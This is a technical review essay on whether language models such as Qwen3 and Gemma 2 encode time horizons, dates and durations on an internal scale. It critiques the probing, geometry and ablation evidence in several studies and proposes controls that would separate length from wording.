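In three-dimensional plots of the last step, the states divide into a short-term and a long-term branch, and within each branch they are still ordered by horizon. The same pattern appears at the following line break. This suggests that the model adds information about its choice while keeping information about the horizon.

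The model may already have formed a preference at the first token despite the overlap there, because the leading components can miss information that accounts for little of the variation. In a separate experiment on the same model, the researchers saw no separation between short-term and long-term options on the first two components, yet a trained probe distinguished them with 99.2% accuracy. A similar probe, trained to predict the eventual choice at each of the four tokens, would show more reliably when information about that choice appears.

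The choices also separate cleanly at the "assistant" token surprisingly early in the network. The researchers place the conversion in layers 18 to 24, but report that the choices are separate from the early layers onward at this token, and even at layer 0 one token later. While a transformer processes a prompt, information passes only from lower layers to higher ones, even across tokens, so the conversion can't cause this early separation. The states may instead reflect words in the prompt that help determine the choice, such as the horizon and the delays, before the model has compared them.

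A different plot fits the proposed layers better. At the last token before the model writes its answer letter, the states for the two choices stay close together through roughly the first 20 layers, begin to diverge around layer 21, and are fully separate by layer 24. This agrees with the patching experiments on the same model, which point to attention in layer 24 as especially important.

The V shape is weak evidence that attention reorganises the information. Unlike the residual stream, which accumulates from layer to layer, the attention output is a new contribution at each layer and need not change smoothly. The researchers measured no layers between 12 and 18, so only a few points support the shape where it begins. The lines could also bend if the first component captured the horizon at one layer and the emerging choice at the next, without either being converted into the other.

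These tokens probably collect many kinds of information that the model uses in its reply. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also gave the model chains of arithmetic, some with errors inserted, and trained probes to detect which chains contained one. The probes were more than 93% accurate from layer 19 onward at both the end of the user's message and the word "assistant". The model may therefore handle time horizons at these tokens much as it handles many other properties of a prompt.

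### Order without a measurement of spacing

The fan is good evidence that hidden states follow the order of the horizons, but it doesn't show how the states are spaced. The researchers calculated Spearman correlations between the component scores and the base-10 logarithm of the horizon. A Spearman correlation uses only ranks, which a logarithm doesn't change, so the results would be the same with the horizon in seconds or with the horizons numbered from 1 to 16. The published account of the geometry doesn't include the coefficients, so readers have to judge the strength of the order from the plots.

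The horizons span such a wide range that a test of their spacing would be unusually informative. The table shows where nine of the 16 horizons would fall on a scale from 0 (one second) to 100 (five centuries). The first column of positions spaces all 16 horizons equally, the second uses a logarithmic scale, and the third uses a linear scale.

| Horizon | Equal steps | Logarithmic scale | Linear scale |
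|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 hour | 7 | 35 | less than 0.001 |
| 1 day | 13 | 48 | less than 0.001 |
| 1 month | 27 | 63 | 0.02 |
| 1 year | 47 | 74 | 0.2 |
| 1 decade | 67 | 83 | 2 |
| 1 century | 87 | 93 | 20 |
| 2 centuries | 93 | 96 | 40 |
| 5 centuries | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Logarithmic, linear and equally spaced arrangements would all give a perfect Spearman correlation, but the gaps between neighbouring horizons would differ. The largest gap would be between one second and one hour on a logarithmic scale, and between two centuries and five centuries on a linear one. Equal spacing would suggest that the model ranks the horizons without representing how much longer one is than another.

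The researchers already have the data for this test. They could average the hidden states for each horizon and test the distances between all 120 pairs of averages, as Cacioli did for durations. *The Other Mind* similarly compared formulas for calendar years. Averaging would also reduce the influence of the rewards and delays if every horizon appeared with a similar mix of them.

A scale that represents size should also extend to horizons outside the range used to find it. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) ran a similar test on the delivery dates of speeches, building a time axis from the embeddings of some dated texts and using it to place others. The models' placements were well ordered for dates between the reference dates, but unreliable for earlier and later ones. The paper's conclusion is that the axis reflects a "local relative ordering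 rather than an absolute magnitude", driven by gradual changes in the topics of the speeches. To test horizons, a researcher could find the axis using only horizons from one day to one decade, then check whether one second and five centuries fall beyond its two ends and at the right distances.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also describe the arrangement as non-linear, because the horizons follow a curve when plotted on two components. They caution that a two-dimensional picture of a 2,560-dimensional space can distort distances. But this kind of projection cannot bend a straight line, so a clear curve in the plot means the averages don't lie on a straight line in the full space. The cause of the curve is less certain. If the second component partly reflects the model's choice, and that choice varies with the horizon, the two together could produce a curve even if the horizon itself lay along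 a straight line.

The researchers call their plots "descriptive rather than inferential" and provide no confidence intervals or formal tests of how well the groups separate. This is reasonable for a first look at the geometry. The plots are much better evidence that an ordered arrangement exists than of exactly where it turns or where the model converts it into a choice.

### One model and one financial task

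All of the evidence about the fan comes from a single model. Rios-Sialer and colleagues repeated their patching experiments on nine Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but not their geometric analysis. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* used linear probes to find a direction between short-term and long-term answers in the larger Qwen3-32B. This makes it more plausible that related models represent time horizons too. But a model could have a direction between two categories without a graded arrangement from seconds to centuries, and models from one family are likely to share many features of their training.

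The prompts are also nearly identical. Every horizon follows the same sentence, in the same field of a problem about household investments. This makes the horizons easier to compare, but their order may depend on the financial setting. "5 years" is a common length for an investment, while "1 second" makes little sense as one, and a model might arrange the same words differently in a question about cooking or climate policy. The researchers list other domains, such as health and careers, as future work.

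Some of the horizons are equivalent in this task. Every option in the printed configuration takes between one day and 100 years to pay out, so a horizon of one second rules out the same investments as a horizon of one hour, and horizons of one, two and five centuries rule out none. If the model represented only which investments could pay out in time, its average states for the three century-scale horizons should be almost the same. Clear, orderly gaps between them would suggest that the model represents differences in the horizon that don't affect which investments can pay out in time.

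## Is the signal a scale of time or only the words that express it?

A model's hidden states for different time horizons could fall in order even if the model never computes how long anything lasts. "Hours" and "decades" appear near different words, so a model that predicts text well needs different hidden states for them. A probe can tell those states apart even if neither encodes a duration.

The text that typically surrounds a unit of time also changes gradually from one unit to the next. Sentences about weeks often mention days or months but seldom centuries. If a model gives similar hidden states to words that appear in similar text, "weeks" will end up between "days" and "months", and all the units may line up from short to long. This rival explanation accounts for both the order of the horizons and the success of the probes without requiring the model to combine a number with a unit.

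### How word counts produce circles and lines

Word2vec and similar methods give each word one fixed vector, which stays the same in every sentence. They learn these static vectors only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, use them to explain why language models arrange months in a circle and years along a curve. Training adjusts the vectors until the inner product of two words' vectors (the sum of the products of their matching components) approximates the score

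*M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / ½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) ≈ log(*P*ᵢⱼ / *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)

Here *P*ᵢⱼ is the probability that words *i* and *j* appear near each other, and *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ reflect how common each word is. The score is 0 if the two words appear together as often as chance predicts, and positive if more often.

Three unit words with invented scores are enough to show the effect. Suppose each word scores 1 with itself, "days" scores 0.5 with "years", "years" scores 0.5 with "centuries", and "days" scores 0.25 with "centuries". Principal component analysis of vectors with these inner products gives the following positions:

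| Word | First component (64% of the variation) | Second component (36%) |
|---|---|---|
| days | −0.61 | 0.26 |
| years | 0 | −0.53 |
| centuries | 0.61 | 0.26 |

The first component orders the words by the length of time they refer to, and the second bends the line into a curve. Rios-Sialer and colleagues reported both the ordering and the curve in the hidden states for time horizons. In this example, both come from three similarity scores, none of which measures how long a day, a year or a century is.

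Karkada and colleagues tested the idea on 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, counting pairs up to 16 words apart. They found that the score for two months depends mainly on the interval between them, so April and June have about the same score as September and November. The same holds for years, and in both cases the score falls roughly exponentially as the interval grows. They call this translation symmetry and prove that when it holds, positions along each principal component follow a sine or cosine wave. The two slowest waves form a circle for months, because December wraps around to January, while years don't repeat and so form an open curve. The hidden states of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model, have similar shapes.

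*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other kinds of symmetry. It derives the circle of months as one case and uses the same mathematics to explain why the vectors for musical chords form the circle of fifths.

A linear probe can also read the order of the years from static vectors. Karkada and colleagues trained probes on 60 of the years from 1900 to 2020 and tested them on the rest. Training error fell as the probe received more of the waves, because a sum of sine waves can approximate a straight line and each extra wave improves the fit. Spelling cannot explain this result, because the method that produces the vectors treats "1945" as a single symbol and does not use the three digits it shares with "1946". Using edit distance to control for the spelling of years would therefore not rule out the waves as an explanation.

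In Gemma 2 2B, by contrast, spelling affects the hidden states for years. The model splits years into digits, and 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar hidden states because they end in the same two digits.

Karkada and colleagues studied months, calendar dates, years and US states, not durations. Extending their theory to durations would first require finding out how the score for a pair of unit words depends on the lengths of time they name. If the score depended on the ratio between the two lengths, the static vectors would have logarithmic spacing, much like the spacing Cacioli found in hidden states. If it depended only on how many places apart the words are in the list from "second" to "century", the spacing would be even. Researchers could check which is true by counting words in a large body of text. Until someone does, log-like spacing is weak evidence against the rival explanation, because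 that explanation might predict it too.

### Is a scale learned from word counts any less a scale?

An internal scale is defined only by how hidden states are arranged, so a scale that the model learned from word counts would still be an internal scale.

Word counts can also reflect real quantities. Karkada and colleagues set the scores between months to zero, as if months appeared together only by chance, and trained 1,000-dimensional vectors on the altered data. The months still formed a circle in the right order. Many other words vary with the season, so "ski" appears near "December" and "beach" near "August". The researchers describe this with a hidden variable *t*, the time of year:

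*P*(*i* | *t*) = *P*(*i*)(1 + *g*(*t* − *t*ᵢ))

Each word *i* has a peak time *t*ᵢ, and *g* is highest when *t* is close to *t*ᵢ. Two words then appear together more often if their peak times are close. Ten highly seasonal words were enough to put the months back in order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The circle therefore comes from the seasons' effect on much of the vocabulary, and not just from writers mentioning neighbouring months together.

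Such an arrangement can still be inaccurate. On a true scale of time, every year would be the same length, but the curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers in great detail. Positions on the curve depend partly on what people choose to write about.

Static vectors exist only for single words, which is a more serious limitation for durations. The vectors for "400" and "days" do not supply a position for "400 days". A scale should put that phrase almost exactly where it puts "57 weeks", which is 399 days, although few texts mention the two together. To do this, a model has to combine the number with the unit. It might start from an order that it learned from word counts and compute the rest in later layers, so both explanations can be partly true. The best evidence for a scale would come from expressions whose position the model could not have learned from the words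 that usually appear around them.

### Probes for short and long horizons

Leaving out time words is one way to reduce their influence. Rios-Sialer and colleagues built two datasets of 500 questions, each with a short-term and a long-term answer. In the explicit dataset, the answers mention time. One question asks what innovation should aim for and offers "Products we can ship this quarter" or "Technologies that matter in 20 years". In the implicit dataset, the answers contain no time words. One question asks what an organisation should focus on and offers "Firefighting and troubleshooting" or "Culture-building and capability development".

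Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote candidate questions for both datasets. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash then scored each pair of answers on a scale from 1 to 5, checking for stray time words and for differences in length, grammar, formality, specificity and sentiment. The researchers revised or discarded pairs that averaged below 3.5. No human validated the labels.

The probes for Qwen3-4B were trained on implicit questions. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* instead trained probes for the larger Qwen3-32B on 400 explicit questions, then tested them on 100 other explicit questions and 300 implicit ones. The table shows the results of both studies, with a range for Qwen3-32B because that study tried four types of probe.

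| Model | Layer | Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0 | implicit | implicit | about 80% |
| Qwen3-4B | 26 | implicit | implicit | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 26 | implicit | explicit | above 95% |
| Qwen3-32B | best for each probe | explicit | explicit | 96% to 99% |
| Qwen3-32B | best for each probe | explicit | implicit | 77% to 84% |

The probes for Qwen3-4B cannot depend on words such as "quarter" or "years", because the answers they were trained on contain no such words. But the test set was small. The researchers used 300 of the implicit questions and kept a fifth of them for testing. If each question supplied two answers, the test set had 120 answers, and an accuracy of 99.2% corresponds to one mistake.

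The transfer to explicit questions shows that the probe learned something the two datasets share, but that may not be time. "Technologies that matter" sounds broader and more ambitious than "Products we can ship", even without the time phrases, so a probe that had learned to detect ambitious language would classify this pair correctly. The two datasets may also share phrasing, since the same model drafted both.

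The drop in Qwen3-32B fits this interpretation. Explicit answers contain two kinds of clue, time words and the general character of the answer, while implicit answers contain only the second. A probe trained on explicit answers can rely partly on time words, so it loses accuracy on answers without them. A probe trained on implicit answers has to use the character of the answer, which explicit answers also have. The two studies also used different models and different ways of collecting hidden states, so the comparison is only suggestive. A fairer test would use the same model to train a probe on each kind of answer and test it on the other.

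The leading principal components of Qwen3-4B's hidden states clearly separate the explicit answers but not the implicit ones. Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute this separation to surface vocabulary. On the implicit dataset, the first component accounted for only 2% to 5% of the variation, so whatever the probe detected there was a small part of the hidden state.

### Why shuffled labels do not rule out vocabulary

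To check their probes, Rios-Sialer and colleagues randomly shuffled the "short" and "long" labels and trained new probes on the same hidden states. These probes were right about 50% of the time at every layer. The researchers conclude that the original signal is "a learned property of the temporal concept".

The control shows that the probes were not simply flexible enough to fit any set of labels. It does not show that they detected time rather than vocabulary, because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and both. Suppose every long-term answer contained the word "build" and every short-term answer contained "fix". A probe that detected "build" would be right every time with the true labels. After shuffling, "build" would appear equally often under both labels, and the same probe would be right half the time.

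A control for vocabulary has to break one of these links and keep the other. One way is to swap the time phrases in the explicit example, giving "Products we can ship in 20 years" and "Technologies that matter this quarter". The probe's labels should also swap if it tracks the horizon, but stay the same if it tracks the character of the rest of the answer.

### Urgency, abstraction and achievement

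The implicit dataset uses ten contrasts, including "fix" and "build", "tactical" and "strategic", and "crisis" and "foundation". Each correlates with time horizon but is not the same thing, since a crisis can last for decades and someone can build a shed in a weekend.

*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* notes that the long-term answers to its implicit questions tend to be preventive, abstract and concerned with whole systems, while the short-term answers tend to be reactive, local and practical. When a system fails, for example, the short-term answer is to contain the damage and the long-term answer is to redesign the architecture. The study therefore treats probe accuracy as evidence that the model separates the two types of answer, but not as evidence that the direction represents time horizon alone.

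A similar problem arises with goals, because long-term goals are often described in words for achievement. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to classify goals as short-term or long-term, using pairs such as cooking a warm dinner for the family and becoming a top chef in the city. The second goal takes longer, but it is also more prestigious. In 74 of the 160 pairs used in the main experiments, the long-term goal was about a career or mastery of a skill. The researchers list this link among the study's limitations.

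The model's mistakes suggest that it classifies goals as short-term or long-term partly by achievement. It misclassified 40 of the original 200 pairs, and the researchers judged 25 of those to be ambiguous. In the other 15, it labelled clearly long-term goals as short-term. Two of these goals were to "catalog moon lore from old hill folk" and to "fire glazed plates for the whole county", which would take years but bring little prestige. The researchers kept only the 160 pairs that the model classified correctly, so their later experiments exclude the cases that could best separate the effect of length from that of achievement.

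A better dataset would vary these features independently of the horizon:

| | Short horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Put out the kitchen fire | Start today on a sea wall for the next century |
| Not urgent | Water the plants sometime this afternoon | Let the forest recover over several decades |
| Achievement | Win tonight's chess final | Become a chess grandmaster |
| No achievement | Wash the dishes | Keep the same garden tidy until retirement |

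A probe for time horizon should separate the two columns in every row. A probe for urgency would separate the first row from the second, and its output would not change between columns. Some of these examples contain time words, so a full dataset would need versions with and without those words.

### What the first layer can contain

The hidden state before the first layer's computation is just the embedding of the current token, so it identifies a word or part of a word. After that computation, it can also include a mixture of information from earlier tokens. But the first layer receives those tokens only as embeddings, before any layer has computed the meaning of a phrase like "redesigning the architecture", so the mixture is close to a weighted list of words.

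The probe's accuracy of about 80% at layer 0 is best read as an estimate of how well word choice alone can separate the implicit answers. Rios-Sialer and colleagues interpret layer 0 similarly in another experiment, where they swapped the outputs of the first layer's components between prompts about different goals and found a large effect on the model's answer. They attributed this effect to the different words in the prompts and left layer 0 out of their conclusions about where the model processes time.

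The rise from about 80% to 99.2% shows that later layers add information. They can combine words into phrases, and so distinguish repairing a pipe from repairing a company's reputation. The added information may be about time, or it may be a better estimate of how abstract or strategic an answer is.

The same reasoning applies to the investment problem. At layer 0, hidden states at the line break before the reply already separate by the option the model will choose. The line break has the same embedding in every prompt, so the difference must come from information that the first layer's attention copied from earlier words. The feed-forward block can combine some of this information, but a single layer has little capacity to convert two durations into lengths and compare them.

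Later layers can inherit this early separation through the residual stream. To show that the model has computed a preference by layer 24, a researcher would need to measure how much better layer 24 predicts the choice than layer 0 does.

### Why ordered unit words would produce the same fan

In the published configuration of the investment problem, each unit covers a separate part of the range of horizons. No horizon given in months is longer than a year, and none given in years is as long as a decade. When two horizons use different units, the unit words alone are therefore enough to tell which is longer. This is true of 108 of the 120 pairs that the 16 horizons form.

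If the hidden states did not encode the numbers, "1 year", "3 years" and "5 years" would have the same position, and horizons within each of the other units would also share a position. The rank correlation between position and length across the 16 horizons would still be 0.99 if the units were in the right order. A nearly perfect correlation would therefore not be evidence that the model had used the numbers.

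The model could also get the remaining 12 pairs right without calculating any lengths, by sorting first by unit and then by number. This rule works for every horizon in the configuration, but would wrongly put "18 months" before "1 year".

### Controls that would separate length from wording

Researchers could change the wording while keeping the length of time the same, or change the length of time while changing as few words as possible. The table lists six ways to do this and, for each, the closest test in the studies discussed so far.

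| Control | Example | What a scale predicts | Closest existing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal lengths in different words | 12 months, 1 year, 365 days | Nearly the same position | Cacioli compared durations in different units |
| Equal numbers with different units, and the reverse | 5 days, 5 decades; 5 days, 18,250 days | The same shift in both pairs | The Qwen3-32B study used day counts for most delays, but only to test choices |
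| Interleaved lengths | 1 year, 18 months, 2 years | Order by length | None in the published grid of horizons |
| Held-out units | Train on hours and years, test on weeks | Correct position for weeks | Gurnee and Tegmark held out centuries, decades and years, but for dates |
| Invented units | "A zorn lasts 90 days" | Position follows the definition | Cacioli gave made-up words an order, but no lengths |
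| Text-only baseline | A probe trained on word counts | Hidden states do clearly better | Rios-Sialer and colleagues trained a probe at layer 0 |

Cacioli's test is the closest to a direct one, and its result counts against a scale. Changing the unit altered the hidden states more than changing the duration did. But he compared whole hidden states, which can hold information about both wording and duration. The hidden states for "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" could differ greatly overall but still have the same position along one direction that represents duration. A researcher could test this by looking for that direction using some of the durations, then measuring the positions of equal durations written in different units along it.

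Holding the number constant tests only the effect of the unit, so a model that represents only the order of the unit words would pass. Holding the unit constant rules out that explanation, but the signal could then reflect the number of digits instead of the length of time. The delays in the Qwen3-32B study include 7, 30, 365 and 3,650 days, each with one more digit than the last. Cacioli found that hidden states jump when a number gains a digit, so a test in days should include pairs such as 100 and 900 days, which differ in length but not in digit count.

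The easiest addition to the investment problem would be interleaved lengths. Adding "36 hours", "10 days", "18 months", "15 years" and "120 years" to the configuration would create at least five pairs in which the longer time has the smaller unit. Sorting by unit would put all of these pairs in the wrong order, with 36 hours before 1 day, for example, and 120 years before 1 century.

If a probe succeeded on a unit held out of its training, such as "weeks", that would show that it had not simply attached a number to each unit word, but not that the language model represents a week as seven days. The language model has seen "weeks" in its own training, and its hidden state for the word may lie between those for "days" and "months" because of the texts in which the words appear.

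An invented unit avoids this problem because the model cannot have learned which words usually appear near it. The prompt could define a zorn as 90 days and set a horizon of "4 zorns", or 360 days. A second version could define a zorn as 900 days, so that "4 zorns" means 3,600 days. If the model represents time on a logarithmic scale, this change should move the state for "4 zorns" by the same amount as changing "1 year" to "10 years". The definitions should use the same unit and similar numbers of words, or the probe might detect the definition instead of the resulting length. Replacing "90 days" with "90 years", for example, would make the ordinary unit words differ again.

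For the implicit questions, a text-only baseline would be more informative than a shuffled-label control. A researcher could train a simple classifier on the words of each answer, or on the average of their static vectors, and then test a probe of the model's hidden states on the questions that the classifier gets wrong. If the probe classified those questions correctly, it would be using information that word choice alone does not supply. The questions would still need to vary urgency, abstraction and achievement independently, because later layers could compute those too.

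A single larger experiment could cover several of these controls. The researcher would give the model many numbers in each unit, including numbers large enough for the units to overlap, and fit the position *s* of each duration along the proposed direction with

*s* = *a* + *b* log *n* + *c*ᵤ

where *n* is the number and *c*ᵤ is a separate constant for each unit. On a logarithmic scale, changing the unit should have the same effect as multiplying the number by the ratio of the two lengths, so with base-10 logarithms the constants for days and years should differ by *b* log 365, or 2.56*b*.

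Suppose that multiplying the number of days by ten moves the hidden state a distance of 10, so *b* is 10. Replacing "days" with "years" should then move it 25.6. If it moved only 8, the unit words would still be in the right order, but with "1 day" at 0, "30 days" would be at 14.8, beyond "1 year" at 8. The model would have ordered the units and the numbers without a common scale of duration. If the constants for all the units had the right values, the hidden states would form a logarithmic scale along that direction, even if the model had first learned the order of the units from word counts.

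## Do models use these representations to produce their answers?

If a model relies on an internal scale, moving a quantity along the scale should change the answer to match. Heinzerling and Inui found this for birth years, but Zhang and Marin-Llobet moved a sentence timer with no consistent effect on the text that followed. The evidence for dates and time horizons is also mixed, partly because removing a direction, swapping hidden states and adding a vector test different things.

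### A readable date that the answer does not need

Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, asked Gemma 2 2B questions such as how many days separate March 15 and June 22. The model answered 42% of them correctly. A linear probe at layer 1, near the start of the network, predicted each date's position on a circle of 365 days with an *R*² of 0.98.

The researchers then removed the probe's directions from the hidden states. Accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points, which is within the range they saw when removing random directions. Accuracy fell to zero when they removed a different set of four directions at the same layer, which they had trained specifically to reduce accuracy. The same procedure worked in three other models.

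| Model | Accuracy, intact | Four trained directions removed | Four random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 44% | 0% | 43.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 42% | 0% | 42.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51% | 0% | 51.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51% | 6% | 51.0% |

The probe's high score may not reflect what the model learned in training. Fadnavis and colleagues also trained date probes on Pythia 1.4B at several stages of its training, and the probe already had an *R*² of 0.956 before training, when the network's weights were random. Even a random network gives each month name and day number its own vector, so a probe can learn which date goes with each combination.

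### How the search for damaging directions works

The search adjusts the directions and leaves the model's weights alone:

1. The researchers start with four random directions at right angles to one another and stack them as the rows of a matrix *U*.
2. They run the model on eight date questions and remove whatever part of the hidden state lies along those directions: *h*′ = *h* − *U*ᵀ*Uh*.
3. They measure how probable the correct answer still is.
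4. They adjust the directions so that their removal makes the correct answer less probable, restore the right angles, and repeat the process 400 times.

The fourth step almost certainly searched for damaging directions, but the paper describes it inconsistently. The written procedure minimises the negative log probability of the correct answer, which would make that answer more probable. Yet the paper reports final values of about −105 for this quantity, which cannot be negative, and elsewhere describes the search as maximising the damage.

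Fadnavis and colleagues call the method distributed alignment search, but that name usually refers to a more demanding procedure. In that procedure, researchers take the part of the hidden state that lies in the subspace and swap it between two prompts. They train the subspace so that the swap produces the other prompt's answer. If swapping June for August changed the answer from 99 days to 160, the subspace would have to carry information about the date. A subspace trained only to damage the model's answers might contain anything the model needs to answer.

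The damage is reproducible. The researchers trained the directions on 232 questions and tested them on 100 others. Five searches from different starting points found subspaces only 12° to 34° apart, and all five reduced accuracy to 2% or less.

### Why random subspaces are nearly perpendicular

To compare the probe's subspace with the damaging one, Fadnavis and colleagues measured the angle between them, which they call the readout–mediator angle. If *P* and *M* each have *k* perpendicular unit directions as rows, the angle is

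θ̄ = (1/*k*) Σ arccos σᵢ(*PM*ᵀ)

The singular values σᵢ are the cosines of *k* angles. The first angle is the smallest between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest between directions at right angles to that first pair, and so on. The subspaces are identical if the average angle is 0° and orthogonal if it is 90°.

The average was 87.9° for four-dimensional subspaces, but two random subspaces would be almost as far apart. To see why, we can take one direction as the first coordinate axis and draw a second at random. The second is a unit vector, so the squares of its *d* components add up to 1. No axis is special, so each square averages 1/*d*. The cosine of the angle between the two directions is the second vector's first component, whose typical size is therefore 1/√*d*.

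| Dimensions | Typical cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 3 | 0.58 | 55° |
| 100 | 0.10 | 84° |
| 2,304 (Gemma 2 2B) | 0.02 | 88.8° |

For two random four-dimensional subspaces of Gemma's hidden states, the average squared cosine is 4/2,304, or 1/576. The typical cosine is therefore 1/24, an angle of 87.6°. So the probe's subspace is about as close to the damaging one as a random subspace would be.

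The researchers recommend that anyone who presents a probe as evidence of a mechanism also report this angle. But their own comparisons show that the angle is a poor guide to whether a subspace matters. The table includes LEACE, a method designed to erase everything a linear probe could read about a property, and a subspace built from gradients, which measure how the answer responds to small changes in the hidden state.

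| Four directions removed from Gemma 2 2B | Angle to the damaging subspace | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.6° | 0.04 |
| Date probe | 87.9° | 0.6 |
| LEACE | 86.8° | none (a rise of 1.0) |
| Gradients | 85.3° | 5 to 6 |
| Leading principal components | 86.7° | 18.5 |

The angle for the leading principal components is less than one degree from the random value, yet removing them eliminates almost half of the model's correct answers. LEACE's subspace is at nearly the same angle, and removing it does no harm. The paper's formula linking the angle to the damage assumes that hidden states vary equally in every direction. But in the paper's measurements of Gemma's average states for each date, most of the variation is in about 12 of the 2,304 dimensions, so a small overlap with one of those dimensions can have a large effect.

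The evidence that the model can answer without the probe's directions therefore comes from the removal experiments. The LEACE result strengthens this evidence, because a single probe might have missed other directions that also encoded the date.

### What the four damaging directions may contain

Fadnavis and colleagues conclude that Gemma uses the four directions to calculate the duration between two dates. But removing the directions seems to do more than erase the dates. After the removal, none of Gemma's answers began with an integer, whereas a model that had lost only the dates would presumably still answer with some number of days. The natural logarithm of the correct answer's probability also fell by about 69, which put it far below the −5.9 that guessing evenly among the numbers from 1 to 365 would give.

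Removing the damaging subspace also took away more of the hidden state. The removed part was about 19% as long as the whole state, compared with 3% for four probe directions and 4% for four random ones. A fairer control would remove an equally large part of the state along directions unrelated to dates.

The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder to look for interpretable features close to the four directions. At layer 1, the closest features respond to forms of "to be", including "is", which is the last word of the prompts. A closely aligned feature for durations, which responds to phrases such as "past 24 hours", appears at layer 24. Fadnavis and colleagues think later layers need the early directions for the calculation. Removing these directions might instead disrupt the place where the model prepares any answer to this kind of question.

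Accuracy on simple sums and counting stayed at 100% after the directions were removed, but accuracy on subtraction problems about taking items from a group fell from 37.5% to 27.5%. The effect on date questions also depends on how they are worded. With a different set of question templates, removing the directions reduced accuracy from 17.5% to 8.5%, so about half as many answers were correct. If the directions were essential for calculating durations, removing them should have about the same effect on both sets of templates.

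Removing the probe's directions may also have done so little because of where the researchers intervened. Judging by the implementation notes, they changed only one token position, apparently the last before the answer. The dates would then have remained intact at their own tokens, and later layers could have retrieved them from there. The result would still show that a date can be readable at one point in the network without affecting the answer, but not that the model never uses the day of the year.

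Other results from the study suggest that the model uses dates later in its computation. The researchers scored each attention head by how strongly it matches dates a fixed number of days apart. The highest scores clustered at about 30 and 61 days, or one and two months. Removing the top ten heads together reduced accuracy by 17.2 percentage points, and layers 11 and 12 accounted for most of the effect. But across all heads, the strength of this pattern had almost no correlation (0.035) with a separate estimate of how much each head affects the answer. The monthly pattern may therefore be common in heads that contribute little to calculating durations.

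### Years that change the answer in the right direction

If changing a representation makes a model give the answer appropriate to another year, that is better evidence that the model uses the representation than if the change only disrupts the answer. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) provide an early example in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* They found that the model GPT-2 small, given sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", assigned much higher probability to endings above 32 than to other endings.

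"How Does GPT-2 Compute Greater-Than?" examines how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The researchers replaced the outputs of individual components with those from a sentence whose first year ended in "01", which rules out almost no endings. They found that attention heads carry the first year to the end of the sentence, where late feed-forward blocks raise the probability of later years. The model evidently uses the order of the years, but it may not treat them as dates, because related tasks activate the same circuit and comparing two-digit numbers would be enough to complete the sentence.

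A year in a prompt can also determine which fact a model recalls. The correct continuation of "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" is "Real Madrid", but if the year is 2020, it is "Juventus". *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) studied such prompts in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It used only questions that each model answered correctly when asked about at least two years with different answers.

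They first blocked attention between particular tokens, a few layers at a time, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. Blocking attention from the name to the year lowered it most in the early and middle layers. Blocking attention from the last token to the year had little effect in the early layers but a larger one from the middle layers onwards. Blocking attention from the words in between, such as "played", had little effect in any layer.

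The year therefore affects the answer by two routes. In the first, the model combines the year with the name, and the result passes to the last token of the prompt. In the second, the year passes directly to the last token, and feed-forward blocks in the upper layers turn it into a preference for the right answer. The model uses both routes for most questions, and their effects add together. If Gemma processes dates in a similar way, erasing a date from the last token at layer 1, as in the removal experiment, would change little because most of the information would not yet have reached that token.

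Niwa and colleagues then used activation patching on pairs of prompts that differed only in the year. In the Ronaldo example, this means saving the hidden state at the end of his name in the 2010 prompt and inserting it into the 2020 prompt. Across pairs, patching raised the score of the correct answer for the first prompt's year and lowered the score of the correct answer for the second prompt's year. The scores of correct answers for other years changed little on average. These results are strong evidence that the state at the name depends on the year and that the model uses it to select a fact.

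This state seems to carry little information about the year itself. Niwa and colleagues estimated how a year shifts the model's hidden states for other people and organisations, then applied that shared shift to the subject of the question. The shared shift recovered at most about a quarter of the effect of the true state. By that point, the model has mostly replaced "2010" with something specific to Ronaldo in 2010. The year could therefore work as a label that picks out a fact, without a position between 2009 and 2011. To test for a scale, researchers could give the model invented facts with start and end dates, then ask about years between those dates. Labels attached to the stated years would not be enough to answer these questions.

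Gemma 2 2B also seems to have a shared representation of years. In *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026) replaced the model's feed-forward blocks with transcoders, which are wider networks that imitate a block's output using features that are mostly inactive at any one time. This makes each feature easier to interpret. The researchers found 31 features, mostly in layers 4 to 7, that contributed at year tokens to the model's answers in every prompt they examined.

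Inverting these features moved the model away from answers that were correct for the stated year and towards answers that were correct most recently. For 2020, the probability of the recent answer minus that of the year-specific answer went from −0.052 to +0.036. Inverting 31 arbitrary features left the difference at −0.050. The features therefore seem to help the model take account of the stated year. But inverting a feature is a larger change than switching it off, so the result doesn't show how well the model would do without these features.

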